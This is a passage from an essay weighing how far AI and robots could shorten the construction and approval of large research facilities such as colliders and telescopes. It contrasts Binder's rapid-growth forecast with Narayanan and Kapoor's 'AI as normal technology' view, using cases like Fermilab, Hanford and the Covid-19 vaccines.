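If capacity would double every year with instant construction, *r* is 0.69. With a construction time of one year, the doubling time rises to about 1.6 years, and with a construction time of two years, it rises to exactly two years. If every factory took as long to build as the Beijing light source, output would double only about every three years. Binder's result therefore depends on factories taking much less time to build than large scientific machines, which they usually do.

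Faster growth would help most with supply. ITER's wire suppliers, working at their peak rate, would need about 55 years to make the wire for the proton stage of CERN's Future Circular Collider. Three doublings of that capacity would cut the time to about seven years. A larger economy can build more colliders at once, but it wouldn't finish any one of them much sooner, because the steps on the critical path must still be done in order.

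The same distinction weakens Binder's answer to critics who think some tasks will resist automation. He replies that if people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Freed workers could ease a shortage of welders, but they could not make concrete cure faster, and such waits take up far more than a twentieth of the schedule on a large research facility.

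Binder also expects a difficult transition, with overall production taking several years to double, electricity generation taking about four, and investors bidding up the price of machinery and construction labour. A laboratory might then have to pay more and wait longer, as it already does for transformers, which data centres also want. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production currently doubles about every three years on average, though this varies widely by type. The supply of precision gears limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output, and Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

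### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. They argue that a new AI method changes the economy only after companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around those products, and that each step has its own speed limit.

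Their main example is electricity, whose benefits hardly showed in productivity figures nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it. A laboratory that adds AI to its existing procedures may likewise gain little until it changes how it designs, orders and inspects. But adoption can be faster. Eight facilities already have Osprey, the control-room assistant, which its developers described only in 2025.

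Their second premise is that high-stakes uses spread slowly because real conditions expose flaws that tests miss. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis. Software that predicts accelerator faults could fail the same way if it learned from logs written after operators had begun to react.

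Self-driving cars show the same limit over a longer period. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion onto real roads had to be safe. Commissioning a first-of-a-kind machine is more like developing self-driving cars than learning chess. Engineers raise the current or the beam power in steps, and a mistake can delay the work by a year, as one did at the LHC in 2008.

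The fast projects fit the account only in part. They support the idea that physical testing sets the pace, since Fermilab found its bad magnets only by running them. But they also show that organisations can act within months when they want something badly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out institutional change, though in their follow-up guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology they call reforming slow institutions much more uncertain than changing users' habits. They cite American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

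The same guide says that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself without outside help, though even then the external bottlenecks would probably remain. AI research shows early signs of automation. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, but he warns that more activity may not mean more scientific progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that adoption will be slow and that AI faces strict speed limits.

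The two camps disagree less about large research facilities than about the economy. Binder accepts that regulation and slow adoption would cause delay, but regards a delay of a few years as unimportant compared with the uncertainty over when such AI will arrive. A few years would also matter little to a collider due in the 2040s. It matters more whether AI and robots would shorten the 15 years of building and the time taken to decide whether to build.

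### Whether institutional limits are fixed

Institutions have shortened their own steps many times, and Fermilab is a useful example because it had no war to justify haste. The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the laboratory, kept representatives on site. One of them, Andy Mravca, asked to attend the meetings where Wilson's staff planned construction so that he could check the plans against safety rules as they were developed. Wilson and Kolb recall that he then obtained approvals from Washington "within days rather than months". The commission applied the same rules as before but no longer made the laboratory wait for a separate review afterwards.

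AI could extend that practice by checking every drawing against the rules on the day an engineer makes it, leaving officials with the points that need judgement. But the arrangement can make officials less independent as safety inspectors. Wilson and Kolb write fondly that their officials were "very much on our team". Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because the same agency promoted nuclear energy and regulated it.

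Emergencies can shorten steps without weakening the evidence. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech took a Covid-19 vaccine from the published viral genome to emergency authorisation in 11 months, when ten years was common. Their main trial still had about 44,000 participants. Companies and governments paid to overlap the stages and to make doses that would have been worthless if the trials had failed. A research facility with enough money could similarly order magnets before final approval and accept the loss if the approval never came.

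Rivalry is a less dependable source of speed. It hurried the B Reactor, whose builders feared a German bomb, but the Superconducting Super Collider lost its funding less than two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Binder expects competition to defeat restrictions on robots, because a state that banned them would lose factories to its neighbors and someone "would say yes". Competition has not done the same for the Thirty Meter Telescope. Spain offered to host it, but the telescope's partners turned the offer down because they could not agree on the financing. A telescope earns no profit that would make new hosts compete hard for it, and it needs a site with a particular kind of sky.

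If AI made CERN's member states several times wealthier, they could much more easily afford a collider costing 15 billion Swiss francs, although they might prefer to spend the money on something else. Wealth would do less to win the consent of people who oppose a project. Many opponents of the telescope on Mauna Kea object to having it there at all. In China too, residents of Lianyungang, the city near the Tianwan reactors, protested in 2016 against a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, and the local government halted the preparations.

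In July 2026 the White House's *A New Golden Age* warned that institutions "built for the last century" would slow even the most capable AI, and added that people would still need to build the instruments by hand. Kapoor and Narayanan agree about the institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they describe an American government weakened by decades of accumulated veto points and procedure, which tempts presidents to act alone. Their essay is about restrictions on AI companies, but emergency orders to speed up construction would also bypass the procedures that hold officials to account.

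### Speed that other people pay for

Whether a faster approval removes a limit depends on how the check itself changed. At Fermilab, the check took place earlier and in parallel with other work, and nobody lost a safeguard. Wilson gave the radiation officer what he called "essentially absolute power" over safety, because a beam of the planned strength could melt metal almost instantly. The laboratory itself bore the delays and expense of the later magnet failures.

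At Hanford the government evicted people without their consent, which sped up the work. Some objections led to lawsuits over compensation, the loss of the valley still matters to the Wanapum, and taxpayers are now funding the cleanup. Citing the B Reactor's 12 to 16 months as proof of what builders can achieve without institutional delay would leave out most of this harm and expense.

Colossus falls between them. The company saved time by reusing a factory, which harmed nobody, and by running turbines without permits, which shifted some of the risk to people breathing the air nearby. The 122-day figure includes both savings, so it doesn't show how long the project would have taken if the company had waited for the permits.

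Some delays, such as a finished application sitting in a queue, can be removed without harming anyone. Others give people time to learn about a project, object to it and be heard. AI could make that time more useful by explaining a plan in plain language or answering residents' technical questions the same day. It could also help a promoter produce arguments faster than a small community can answer them. Shortening the consultation would then weaken it, even if the legal requirements stayed the same.

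DeBardeleben proposes a gradual approach to safety decisions. Agents would do low-risk work on their own, a separate review would decide which results count as evidence, and institutions could adjust these limits as they gathered evidence of how the agents performed. He also wants controls that can pause the agents at machine speed. Under such rules, a regulator might let software clear routine welds after it had matched human inspectors on thousands of them, while keeping the power to stop the job.
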